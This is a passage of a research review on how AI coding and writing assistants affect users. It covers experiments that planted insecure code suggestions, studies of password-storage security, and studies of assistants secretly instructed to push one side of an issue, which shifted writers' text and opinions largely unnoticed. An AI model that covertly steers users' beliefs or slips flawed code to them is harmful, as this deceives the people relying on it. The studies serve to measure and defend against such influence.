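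The table gives the number of developers whose final code had each flaw. The numbers in brackets are the cases in which the flaw came from an accepted suggestion. One person without a tool did not complete the encryption task.

| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
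| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

The planted flaws ended up in 70% to 90% of the generator group's solutions and 30% to 40% of the completion group's. The generator group therefore caught at most 10% to 30% of them, depending on the flaw.

The planted suggestion had no measurable effect in the database task, so the bracketed numbers are misleading there. All nine vulnerable programs in the generator group contained the suggested code, but nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same mistake. The one who avoided it told the interviewer that repeated fixes for other errors had "unintentionally made it secure". On the other flaws, the generator group did worse than the no-tool group by 56 percentage points (fixed key), 69 points (encryption mode) and 50 points (command injection).

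The developers without a tool do not seem to have been more careful. Four of them found the same web page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. Eight wrote a safe system command because the Python function they chose leaves the shell off by default, and they never considered turning it on. The database library had no safe default, and nearly everyone failed. A bad suggestion apparently did the most damage where it replaced a safe example or a safe default.

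The experiment had no group whose tool suggested secure code, so its comparisons with the no-tool group, like those in any access study, can't separate the effect of the insecure suggestions from the effect of having a tool. For example, the generator users searched the web less, which could have affected their code whatever the tool suggested.

### What can ten people per group show?

Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the two tools in how many planted flaws people accepted (χ² = 20.5). The test pools all four flaws, which people accepted in 33 of 40 cases with the generator and 13 of 40 with the completion tool. It treats these 80 results as independent, although they came from only 20 people.

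Counting flaws per person avoids this problem. Seven of the ten generator users submitted all four planted flaws. Nobody who used the completion tool submitted more than three, and three people submitted none. A rank test on these counts gives a p value of about 0.003, so the difference between the tools is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same test can compare each tool group with the no-tool group. This comparison counts every flaw, whatever its origin, and leaves out the developer who did not finish the encryption task. The generator group did clearly worse than the no-tool group (p ≈ 0.004). The completion group also did worse on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13).

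For any single flaw, groups of ten can reveal only very large differences. If two people in one group have a flaw, eight in the other must have it for the difference to reach the 5% threshold on Fisher's exact test. For command injection, two people in one group had the flaw and seven in the other, which gives a p value of 0.07. The equal scores on the database task are compatible with a true difference of about 30 points in either direction.

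### What did the developers notice?

Twelve of the 30 developers, four in each group, worked mainly in cybersecurity, but they did not do consistently better than the others. With the generator, the specialists submitted 11 of a possible 16 planted flaws and the other developers 22 of 24. With the completion tool, the specialists did worse, submitting 9 of 16 while the others submitted 4 of 24. All six non-specialists with the completion tool used a secure encryption mode, but only one of the four specialists did. Groups of four and six are too small to show that expertise makes people worse, but the results make it unlikely that specialists reliably catch such flaws, at least under these conditions.

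The interviews afterwards found that most of the specialists already knew about the security problems the tasks raised, and that some had sensed the study was about security. The interviewers asked everyone whether they had noticed the flaws in the suggested code, but the paper gives no count of how many had. Most specialists said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available and did not know good cryptographic practice well. One had originally chosen a secure encryption mode, but when an unrelated error appeared, he accepted the completion tool's suggestion of the insecure ECB mode. He then got an error about the key's length and accepted the suggested fixed key as well, because he trusted the tool to supply "a key of the perfect length".

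Oh and colleagues found no significant correlation between general programming experience and accepting the planted flaws. In the Gemini study by Jost and colleagues, however, experience was associated with more secure code.

Most generator users skimmed the code, checked that it produced the expected output, and submitted it. Four were not confident that they understood it. Only three of the ten avoided even one planted flaw, for different reasons. One, a security specialist, corrected the database query and added a filter for special characters to the system command. The researchers counted this command as secure, although the filter blocked only three characters and shells offer other ways to add a second command. He also tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors, was short of time, and used the fixed one.

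Another specialist rejected two of the three suggestions because he doubted the code would work. He said he would have happily used it if he had known the tool was reliable, so his caution had little to do with security. The third person, who was not a specialist, did the system-command task without the tool. She had realized during an earlier task that starting with it left her "thinking its suggested code was the only way to go".

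### Why do people keep whole blocks more often?

The researchers' observations suggest that the completion group's figures were lower mainly because people used less of the tool's code, rather than because they checked it better. A completion tool needs some code to complete, and most people in this group began by looking for an example on the web. Five pasted what they found, and the tool made no suggestion when a whole snippet was pasted at once. Three others retyped code from a web page and often ignored the tool's suggestions because they already knew what they meant to write. The generator could supply the first version of the program, so its users had less reason to look elsewhere.

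People may also check a block less carefully than a short completion. A completion that fills in the encryption mode shows the programmer only that choice, while a block includes it among several lines that work, and running the program doesn't reveal the flaw. Rejecting a block also takes more work, because the programmer has to find or write a replacement for all of it. These are plausible reasons for a lower detection rate, but this experiment cannot confirm them. Oh and colleagues report what ended up in the final programs, not how many flawed suggestions each person saw and rejected. Logs like those Sandoval and colleagues kept for their shopping-list project, which recorded both, would help. A stricter test would give everyone the same flawed code at the same stage of the task, as a block for some people and one line at a time for others.

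People's stated trust in these tools does not predict this pattern. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students. About 51% said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, compared with 12% for generators. In the experiment, however, people accepted far more of the generator's flawed code. The survey and the experiment involved different people, and most respondents were thinking of IntelliSense as the completion tool, which mainly lists the functions available in a library and has fewer chances to be wrong. Even so, general distrust of generators evidently does not stop people from using a particular block of code that runs.

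### Does it help to ask for security?

Several studies have used password storage to find out when programmers think about security. A safe program stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Before hashing, the program adds a salt, a random string that gives two users with the same password different hashes. Functions designed for passwords, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow, so that someone who steals the database cannot test guesses quickly.

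*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) describes how programmers handled password security before AI assistants became common. Participants whose instructions did not mention security generally did not think about storing passwords safely, and a number of them did not feel responsible for it. Yet most could explain hashing and salting in detail when an interviewer asked.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated the task in two studies with ordinary assistants and no planted flaws. In the larger one, 80 freelance developers, in four groups of 20, wrote code to register a new user. One group received no extra instruction, one had to use an AI tool of their choice, one had to store the password securely, and one had to do both. The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7 and treated 6 as the industry standard. They then asked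 anyone whose code stored readable passwords to make it secure. The last column of the table gives the average scores after these revisions.

| Extra instruction | Stored readable passwords at first | Met industry standard at first | Average first score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store securely | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
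| Both | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Of the 40 developers whose instructions included one sentence about security, 9 stored readable passwords, compared with 32 of the 40 who didn't receive it. Telling people to use AI without mentioning security brought no improvement, and that group's slightly lower scores may be due to chance. Asking developers to revise their code also worked well. Of the 41 who were asked, 35 submitted a new version, and the group that had started with no extra instruction finished with the highest average score. Many of these developers could evidently store a password safely but had not treated it as part of the job.

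Yardim and colleagues also conclude that using AI improves security when developers are told both to use it and to store the password securely. In that group, those who used an assistant scored significantly higher than those who did not. But the developers chose whether to use one, so this comparison is not randomized. Six of the seven who ignored the instruction to use AI also stored readable passwords at first, which suggests that some of them paid little attention to any of their instructions. When the randomized groups are compared, developers told only to store the password securely did at least as well as those also told to use AI.

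The smaller study, with 21 computer science students in a laboratory, looked more closely at how people decide what to accept. Fourteen said they did not trust an assistant's suggestions about security, mainly because its information might be out of date or its code might have security holes. Eleven stressed the importance of checking its answers, but only two students checked every piece of code before using it. The paper's title comes from a student who used no AI in the study but said he would have done so otherwise, because if the code did not already work, the tool could not make it worse. That is reasonable if all that matters is whether the program runs, but a suggestion that fixes broken code can also introduce a security hole.

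The students mostly treated security as necessary only if the task required it. One student, whose instructions did not mention security, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The answer recommended bcrypt among several other changes. The student made every change except that one, and later said that in a company the password would have been stored securely. Students whose instructions mentioned security asked the assistant directly about hashing, and some got safe code they could not have written themselves. One did not know what a salt was but submitted a salted hash copied from ChatGPT.

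Two students who had received both instructions got a recommendation for bcrypt but used a worse method because bcrypt requires an external library. One could not install the library and asked for a way to hash a password without it. ChatGPT offered SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash function, with no salt, and the student used it. The other preferred to avoid external libraries and also ended up with SHA-256, although with a salt.

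### Do warnings stop people from accepting flawed code?

A general request for security does not identify the flaw in a particular suggestion. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested more specific help in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*. They gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of these, an assistant resembling ChatGPT was set up to suggest MD5, an old and very fast hash function that is unsuitable for passwords. The researchers studied the effects of security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and guidelines from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and NIST, the American standards agency.

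All of these measures raised awareness of security. But 32% of the developers who received a notice about insecure AI recommendations still accepted a weak suggestion because they mistakenly believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice. If only one group of about 19 people received the notice, 32% would be six people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%.

The mistaken belief is more informative than the exact rate because it differs from the neglect that Yardim and colleagues mostly saw. An instruction helps people who know what to do but have not thought of doing it. Someone who thinks MD5 is safe can read a warning, agree that security matters, and still keep the code. About half of the freelancers in their study had misconceptions about password storage. Six people declined to revise their programs even after the researchers asked them directly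 for secure storage. All six believed the password was already protected, but they had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key.

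## Do opinionated writing assistants change what people write and believe?

An essay that takes the assistant's side is harder to interpret than a security flaw, which can be found by inspecting the program. The suggestions may have changed the writer's mind, changed only the text, or saved the writer from typing an opinion they already held.

Jakesch and colleagues therefore measured both the text and the writers' opinions. They were looking for what they call "latent persuasion", in which a language model produces some views more often than others, which makes those views easier to write down, and users drift toward them. Unlike ordinary persuasion, in which somebody composes a message to win over an audience, this can happen without anyone intending to persuade.

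### The social media experiment

The researchers recruited 1,506 American adults online and asked them to write a reply of at least five sentences to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. They chose this topic because people have mixed views on it but are not usually entrenched. They randomly assigned 508 people to an assistant that favored social media, 491 to one that criticized it, and 507 to write without an assistant.

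The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers put a hidden instruction before the writer's text to have the model explain why social media was good, or why it was bad. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, the suggestions began to shift toward that view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. In a sample of the suggestions, 86% of those that were complete sentences supported the intended side, compared with 62% of those that finished a sentence the writer had begun.

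A separate group of 500 people labeled the 9,223 sentences in the finished posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Without an assistant, people called social media bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favorable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad.

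These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are presumably odds ratios rather than a doubling of the shares. An odds ratio of 2.04 raises a share of 28% to about 44%, and an odds ratio of 2.0 raises 38% to about 55%. The paper's other main result supports this reading. On a scale from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), each assistant moved the average sentence score by about 0.29, which puts the critical group's average at about −0.39. If 76% of that group's sentences had been negative about social media, another 37% would have had to be positive to produce this average, for a total above 100%.

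The shift of 0.29 is half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The paper's 95% interval, 0.25 to 0.33, is about as wide as it would be if every sentence were treated as a separate observation. Treating each person as one observation instead gives an interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.36, which still shows a clear effect on the writing.

### How much of the change was accepted text?

People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. They wrote another 25% together with the model, usually by starting a sentence and accepting the rest, and took 11.5% entirely from suggestions. About one person in four accepted nothing, while one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the model.

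These shares allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference came directly from the suggestions. The posts of the two assisted groups differed by about 0.58 on the scale from −1 to +1. If the suggestions people accepted were as one-sided as the ones they saw, sentences taken entirely from suggestions would differ by 1.6 to 1.7 between the groups, and jointly written sentences by 0.9 to 1.2. Weighted by their shares, these sentences would account for 0.40 to 0.51 of the 0.58 difference. Most of the effect on the writing could therefore come from the suggested text itself, and a smaller part from sentences people wrote alone.

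Paid participants may accept suggestions just to finish sooner, but hurry is evidently not necessary for the effect. It was still 0.20 (d = 0.34) among people who spent four to six minutes on the post, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. The effect was larger, at 0.38, among those who finished in under 160 seconds. This difference is weaker evidence of how much hurry contributes, because accepting a lot of text also makes people faster, so the fast group includes many people who accepted a lot for whatever reason.

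### Did the writers' opinions change as well?

After the writing task, the participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers separated this question from the writing task to make its purpose less obvious. Of the participants who wrote without an assistant, 35% answered that social media is good, compared with 45% of those who used the favorable assistant. Compared with no assistant, the effect was d = 0.22 for the favorable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one.

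In standard deviations, these shifts are less than half as large as the shift in the writing, so the posts exaggerate how far people's opinions had moved. The two assisted groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. Merely having an assistant cannot explain this difference, because both groups had one.

The study has no proper measure of what people thought beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues worried that people who stated an opinion before writing would feel committed to it, so they asked participants only at the end what they had believed before the discussion. The groups' answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment should have made their real prior opinions nearly equal. Chance may have contributed to the difference, but the experiment probably altered what people remembered or were willing to report.

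The main results compare randomly assigned groups, so this does not threaten them, but it does affect findings that depend on whether the writer and the assistant agreed. One such finding is that people whose views matched the assistant's accepted more of its suggestions. That is plausible, but the matching group would also include anyone who accepted many suggestions, came to agree with them, and then recalled having always thought so.

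Participants might also have guessed the purpose of the study and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked, about 14% mentioned that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Guessing could explain the whole ten-point rise in favorable answers only if about seven in ten of these people switched to "good" because of it. This seems unlikely, though some participants may have suspected the purpose without writing it down.

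Few people seemed to notice that the suggestions were one-sided. Only 10% of those whose recalled opinion matched the assistant's disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose opinion did not match, 30% disagreed, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. The question about balance is an imperfect measure of awareness, because a person can recognize that every suggestion favors one side and still find each of them reasonable.

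The same team repeated the experiment with a different topic, and the writing assistant again influenced participants, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

### A second study, with opinions measured in advance

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, and registered their plans before collecting the data. The fullest news report is Dolan's (2026) *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

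In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. One group had no help. Another saw GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words each, all favoring the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on several unrelated topics that helped disguise the study's purpose.

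On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the biased assistant ended up, on average, almost half a point closer to its position than people without help. That is almost an eighth of the distance between "no" and "yes". Most people may have moved slightly, or a minority could have changed their answer by a point or more. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

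In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward the position in its suggestions, while people who wrote alone did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* puts the shift across the whole study at almost half a point and reports that roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

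Measuring opinions weeks in advance solves the problem of unreliable recall, because people cannot revise answers the researchers already have. After several weeks, many people will not remember exactly what they said. The range of topics also matters, because people tend to have firmer views on the death penalty than on whether social media is good for society. Jakesch and colleagues had identified the effect on entrenched opinions as an open question.

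The later design is weaker in one respect. The first experiment had no group whose assistant argued against standardized tests, and in the second, the suggestions on each topic leaned only one way. Both experiments mainly compare people who had a biased assistant with people who had none. Like access studies, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bias from the effect of using an assistant. Using an assistant probably wouldn't by itself make people favor standardized tests, but a group with a balanced assistant would have shown how much of the shift came from the bias.

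### Information, social pressure or changed behavior?

Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways the suggestions could have influenced people. The suggestions could have contained new facts or arguments. Writers could have felt social pressure to agree with the assistant, as they might with another person. Or the suggestions could have changed how people formed an opinion, including through self-persuasion, by drawing their attention to one side and leading them to write in its favor.

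The researchers doubt that new information explains the whole effect, partly because the assistant's influence on the posts was visible from the first sentence and stayed about the same throughout. They argue that convincing arguments would have changed the posts gradually. This is fairly weak evidence, because the graph tracks what people wrote rather than what they believed. An accepted suggestion changes the first sentence immediately, even if the writer's opinion takes several minutes to change. Their other reason, that most people did not notice the influence, is not decisive either, because people can learn an argument from a source without noticing that the source is one-sided.

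The later study provides a better test because one group read a list of the model's arguments but received no suggestions while writing. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted less than those of people with the assistant. If reading the arguments were all that mattered, the two groups should have shifted about equally.

The list and the assistant also differed in how they presented the arguments. People read the list before they began, while the suggestions arrived one at a time and fitted the sentence in progress. Some people may have skimmed the list or forgotten much of it by the time they were writing, so people with the assistant may have taken in more of the same arguments. The result makes it unlikely that having the arguments available is enough to produce the full effect, but information could still explain part of it. A closer comparison would be to show everyone the same suggestions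 at the same moments in the task but prevent some people from inserting them.

The evidence for social pressure is thin. In the social media experiment, 84% of the people whose views matched the assistant's said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it was not. But a writer who thinks a source is knowledgeable may take its arguments more seriously without trying to please it, which is informational influence rather than social pressure. Jakesch and colleagues had presented the assistant as a tool without a personality, and found no sign in people's comments that they felt obliged to follow it. Neither study compared an assistant that seemed like a person with one that did not.

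As evidence that the assistant changed people's views by changing what they wrote, the researchers point out that people who often accepted suggestions were also strongly influenced. This fits the idea that people persuade themselves by writing, but the correlation would exist without any persuasion, because people are more likely to accept suggestions they already agree with. The comparison with the list supports self-persuasion more directly, because people with the assistant accepted suggestions as they wrote, which people who read the list did not do.

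Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a specific mechanism, but she named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and "biased scanning" as candidates. In biased scanning, a person who works on one side of a question more easily recalls the arguments for that side when asked for an opinion.

### What about people who accepted nothing?

People who accepted no suggestions could still have persuaded themselves of the assistant's position, because self-persuasion depends on the position a person expresses, not on who supplied the wording. Someone can reject the assistant's sentence about bullying on social media and then write their own sentence about bullying.

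In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a similar writing task, while showing them a replay of their session. They also reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment, using a language model to sort the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics such as loneliness, addiction and staying in touch with friends.

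In the interviews, people described reading a suggestion, asking themselves whether they agreed with it, and then adding their own experience. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Another rejected a suggestion but still wanted to put their own "spin" on it. Two people wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disagreed with, so a suggestion can influence what people write even when they reject it.

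The logs show a similar pattern. The odds that a topic appeared in a post were 3.97 times as high when people had seen at least one suggestion on it as when they had seen none. In the text people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it in the post, almost two of which people had written themselves.

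Part of this correlation must come from the writers' influence on the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so a person already writing about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives stronger evidence that suggestions influence the choice of topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. But those comparisons include suggestions that people accepted, so they do not isolate what people wrote in their own words.

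Participants who accepted no suggestions are not a random sample. People who dislike standardized tests have more reason to reject suggestions that praise them, so this group probably started out further from the assistant's position than the average participant. If so, comparing their final opinions with those of everyone who wrote alone would understate the effect. In the second experiment, comparing each person's earlier and final opinions would show directly how far they moved.

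The effect among people who accepted no suggestions therefore counts against the idea that opinions change only when people adopt the assistant's wording, but not against self-persuasion in general. To find evidence against self-persuasion, researchers would need people whose essays did not lean toward the assistant's view at all but whose opinions still moved toward it. That would favor informational influence, or biased scanning during reading. Judges could help test for this by rating the essays of people who accepted nothing, as they rated the posts in the social media experiment.

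### Why did warnings not help writers?

Most people in the first experiment had not noticed the bias, so Williams-Ceci and her co-authors expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted measurably less than those of people who received no warning.

Warnings do seem to work when a model openly tries to persuade people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,992 people in which a general warning significantly reduced a model's influence on a combined measure of political attitudes and a decision about donating money (p = 0.001). The researchers detected no difference in the effect of warnings across the topics and studies they pooled.

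*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a model tried to talk them out of misconceptions. Some participants first read that the model was biased toward the political party they opposed. A strong version of this message reduced persuasion by 28% and a milder one by 23%. Both reduced persuasion more than a message that mentioned bias without saying in which direction. The messages also left more people believing false things.

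The contrast with writing may be smaller than it looks, because even the strong message left almost three quarters of the persuasion intact. If Williams-Ceci and her co-authors divided their 1,097 participants equally among four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, early warning, late warning), and answers had a standard deviation of about one point, their experiment had only a little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a 28% reduction in a half-point shift. Their result makes it unlikely that warnings remove the effect, but a modest benefit is still possible.

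There are also reasons to expect warnings to help writers less. A person who hears that a chatbot is biased can discount its whole argument, but writers mostly judge one sentence at a time, and a biased assistant can offer many sentences that are true or at least agreeable. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". A warning that an assistant favors one side also doesn't identify the arguments it leaves out.

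Many of the people in those interviews also felt in control, because they could reject or edit anything. One argued that the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they had turned down some of its suggestions. But the writers had no control over which ideas the assistant suggested, and its suggestions tended to interrupt them while they were still thinking of their own.

People warned after the task have already written their essays. If writing them shifted their opinions, learning about the bias may not be enough to reverse the shift. This would fit self-persuasion, but the experiment is too small to be strong evidence for it. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings may need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This seems sensible, since the interviews suggest that AI has much of its influence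 before a person has finished thinking, but neither experiment tested it.

### Do other researchers find the same thing?

Four of the six researchers behind the second study also worked on the social media experiment, so the second study is not an independent replication. The closest test by another team involves judgments about people rather than public issues. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 672 people read the résumés of Jennifer and John, two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job. Participants then wrote an evaluation of each candidate with an autocomplete tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

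The suggestions about John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group saw suggestions that stressed warmth, another saw ones that stressed competence, and a third saw neutral ones. People had to call up suggestions at least eight times but did not have to use them. They accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer, and 39% of the words in her evaluations came from the tool.

As intended, people who saw suggestions about competence used more words related to competence in their evaluations, and those who saw suggestions about warmth used more words related to warmth. The table gives some of the later judgments, with about 220 people in each group.

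| Judgment | Suggestions stressed warmth | Neutral suggestions | Suggestions stressed competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hire Jennifer | 39.7% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| Would rather work with Jennifer (number of people) | 158 | 149 | 126 |
| Average salary offer, John minus Jennifer | $671 | $984 | $356 |

The suggestions clearly affected how likeable Jennifer seemed. The competence group rated her as less warm and friendly, and fewer of them preferred her as a colleague. The groups did not differ significantly in whom they chose to hire (p = 0.49).

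This null result is fairly weak evidence that suggestions leave decisions unchanged. The difference between the warmth and competence groups was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −4 to 14. That interval includes an effect as large as the ten-point shift in the social media survey.

The salary result is also less certain than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues conclude that suggestions about competence eliminated the pay gap because the gap was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in this one. Their conclusion should instead rest on a test of whether the gap differed between groups. Based on the reported statistics, the gap differed by $628 between the neutral and competence groups, with a standard error of about $450 (p ≈ 0.16). The gap was also smaller with suggestions about warmth than with neutral ones, the opposite of what we would expect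 if stereotypes about women had driven it.

People who saw or accepted more suggestions did not consistently offer Jennifer a higher salary or hire her more often, so this experiment does not confirm the link between acceptance and influence found in the social media study. Participants could also see their written evaluations while they rated the candidates' traits. Some may have based their ratings on that text, which contained the tool's words, without having formed a lasting impression of their own.

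Smaller suggestions can have limited effects even on what people write. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories with or without next-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. Some suggestions followed stereotypes, such as making a doctor a man, and others went against them.

Suggestions that went against the stereotype sometimes led people to write more stories that also went against it. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than the stereotypical ones, and in every scenario at least half of the stories that took a side followed the stereotype. Single words may have less influence than whole sentences, or expectations about gender may be harder to change than opinions about social media. Baumler and Daumé did not vary the length of the suggestions, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They also did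 not measure whether the writers' beliefs changed.

### What if nobody has set the assistant to take a side?

An assistant can change the position a text takes even when it hasn't been told to favor one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had none (p = 0.017). That comparison involved only about 70 people. People also appear to have been classified as heavy or light users by how they worked. If so, those without a strong opinion may have been more likely to let the model write the essay.

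In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found a change in a different direction, with writers seeming more opinionated when they had used AI. They had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and asked 11,091 others to judge the writers without knowing who had used it. The two results are compatible because one comes from a general question about happiness and the other from requests for political opinions. A model may write a balanced essay in response to an open question but make a stated opinion sound firmer than the writer intended.

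Writers objected to many of the changes in how they came across but, as with the warnings, knowing about them did not stop writers from preferring the AI-assisted text. Röttger and colleagues did not show that the writers' opinions had become firmer, but they found, with a further 8,798 readers, that AI writing persuaded people more when it distorted the writer's views more. An assistant can therefore influence a text's readers even if the writer's opinion has not changed.

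### How long does the shift last?

Both studies of opinionated assistants surveyed people's opinions after they wrote, but neither followed up weeks or months later to see whether any change in their opinions lasted. The second study also surveyed people weeks before the task, but this only provides a baseline. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, but pointed out that people use real assistants repeatedly. Repeated use could reinforce a small shift, or people could learn to ignore the suggestions.

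A follow-up would be fairly easy to run. After the social media experiment, the researchers held a second session to explain the experiment and its results. They invited everyone who had taken part in the experiment or the pilot studies, and 1,469 people completed the session. If the researchers had repeated the survey question about social media at the start, they could have measured how much of the shift remained.

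## Do suggestions narrow the range of what people produce?

Most suggestions in the experiments so far contained a flaw, an opinion or a stereotype. Suggestions with none of these can still make different people's output more alike. Researchers can detect this only by comparing people's texts.

Suppose four people each think of a present for a grandmother, and a judge rates the ideas out of ten. Working alone, they propose a scarf (3), a bird feeder (4), some jazz records (5) and a pottery class (6). With an assistant, the first three all propose a book of family photographs (6, 7 and 7), and the fourth proposes a pottery class with a grandchild (8). Everyone's score has improved, and the average has risen from 4.5 to 7, but the group now has two ideas instead of four. The lost variety hardly matters to someone who needs one present, but it may matter a good deal to a shop that wants to stock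 a range of them.

### Three ways to measure similarity

The simplest measure divides the number of distinct ideas by the total, which gives 4/4 without the assistant and 2/4 with it. The result depends on how the researchers decide which ideas are distinct, since a photo book and a photo calendar could count as one idea or two.

Researchers can also measure repeated wording by listing every run of, say, five words in a set of texts and dividing the number of different runs by the total number of runs. A lower ratio means the texts repeat one another more. This method detects copied wording but not the same point made in different words.

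The third method uses an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we treat two lists a and b as arrows, their cosine similarity is

(a·b) / (|a|·|b|)

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (4, 3) and (0, 5) have a similarity of 15/25 = 0.60. Real embeddings can have thousands of numbers, and the scores depend on the embedding model and the topic. A rise of 0.01 can be noticeable in one study and trivial in another.

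### From predictable captions to similar essays

Research on this question began with phone keyboards. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each. For four captions, the keyboard always showed its three most likely next words; for another four, it showed them only when its confidence was fairly high; and for the remaining four, it showed no suggestions. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, even if suggestions were hidden.

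Captions averaged 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 with constant suggestions, a difference of 1.1 words (95% interval 0.7 to 1.6). Arnold and colleagues suspect that writers sometimes replaced a word with a suggested one, such as "man" for "baseball player", and sometimes skipped a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" on the keyboard, tap it, and never mention the color. Saving effort cannot be the whole reason, because people wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter.

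The study did not compare different people's captions with each other, leaving that for later work. More predictable captions are probably more alike, especially because this keyboard had no information about the photograph when it made its predictions.

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When writing with a model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but did not have to accept any.

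| Measure | No assistant | Base model | Feedback-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of an essay's main points to those of other essays on the topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Different five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all main points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Essays written with the feedback-tuned model were significantly more alike than those in either of the other groups. The base model had no significant effect, but it may have had a small one, since its figures fall between those of the other two groups on every measure in the table.

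Comparing the two models is more informative than comparing writers with and without an assistant, because both groups had an assistant and used it about equally. Writers accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions from each model, and the models supplied 36% (base) and 32% (feedback-tuned) of the characters in the essays. But the five continuations that the feedback-tuned model offered at any one time overlapped with each other almost twice as much as the base model's did (0.20 versus 0.11). Training on human feedback generally makes a model favor fewer continuations, which may improve each suggestion while making the suggestions different writers see more alike.

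### Better stories that resemble each other

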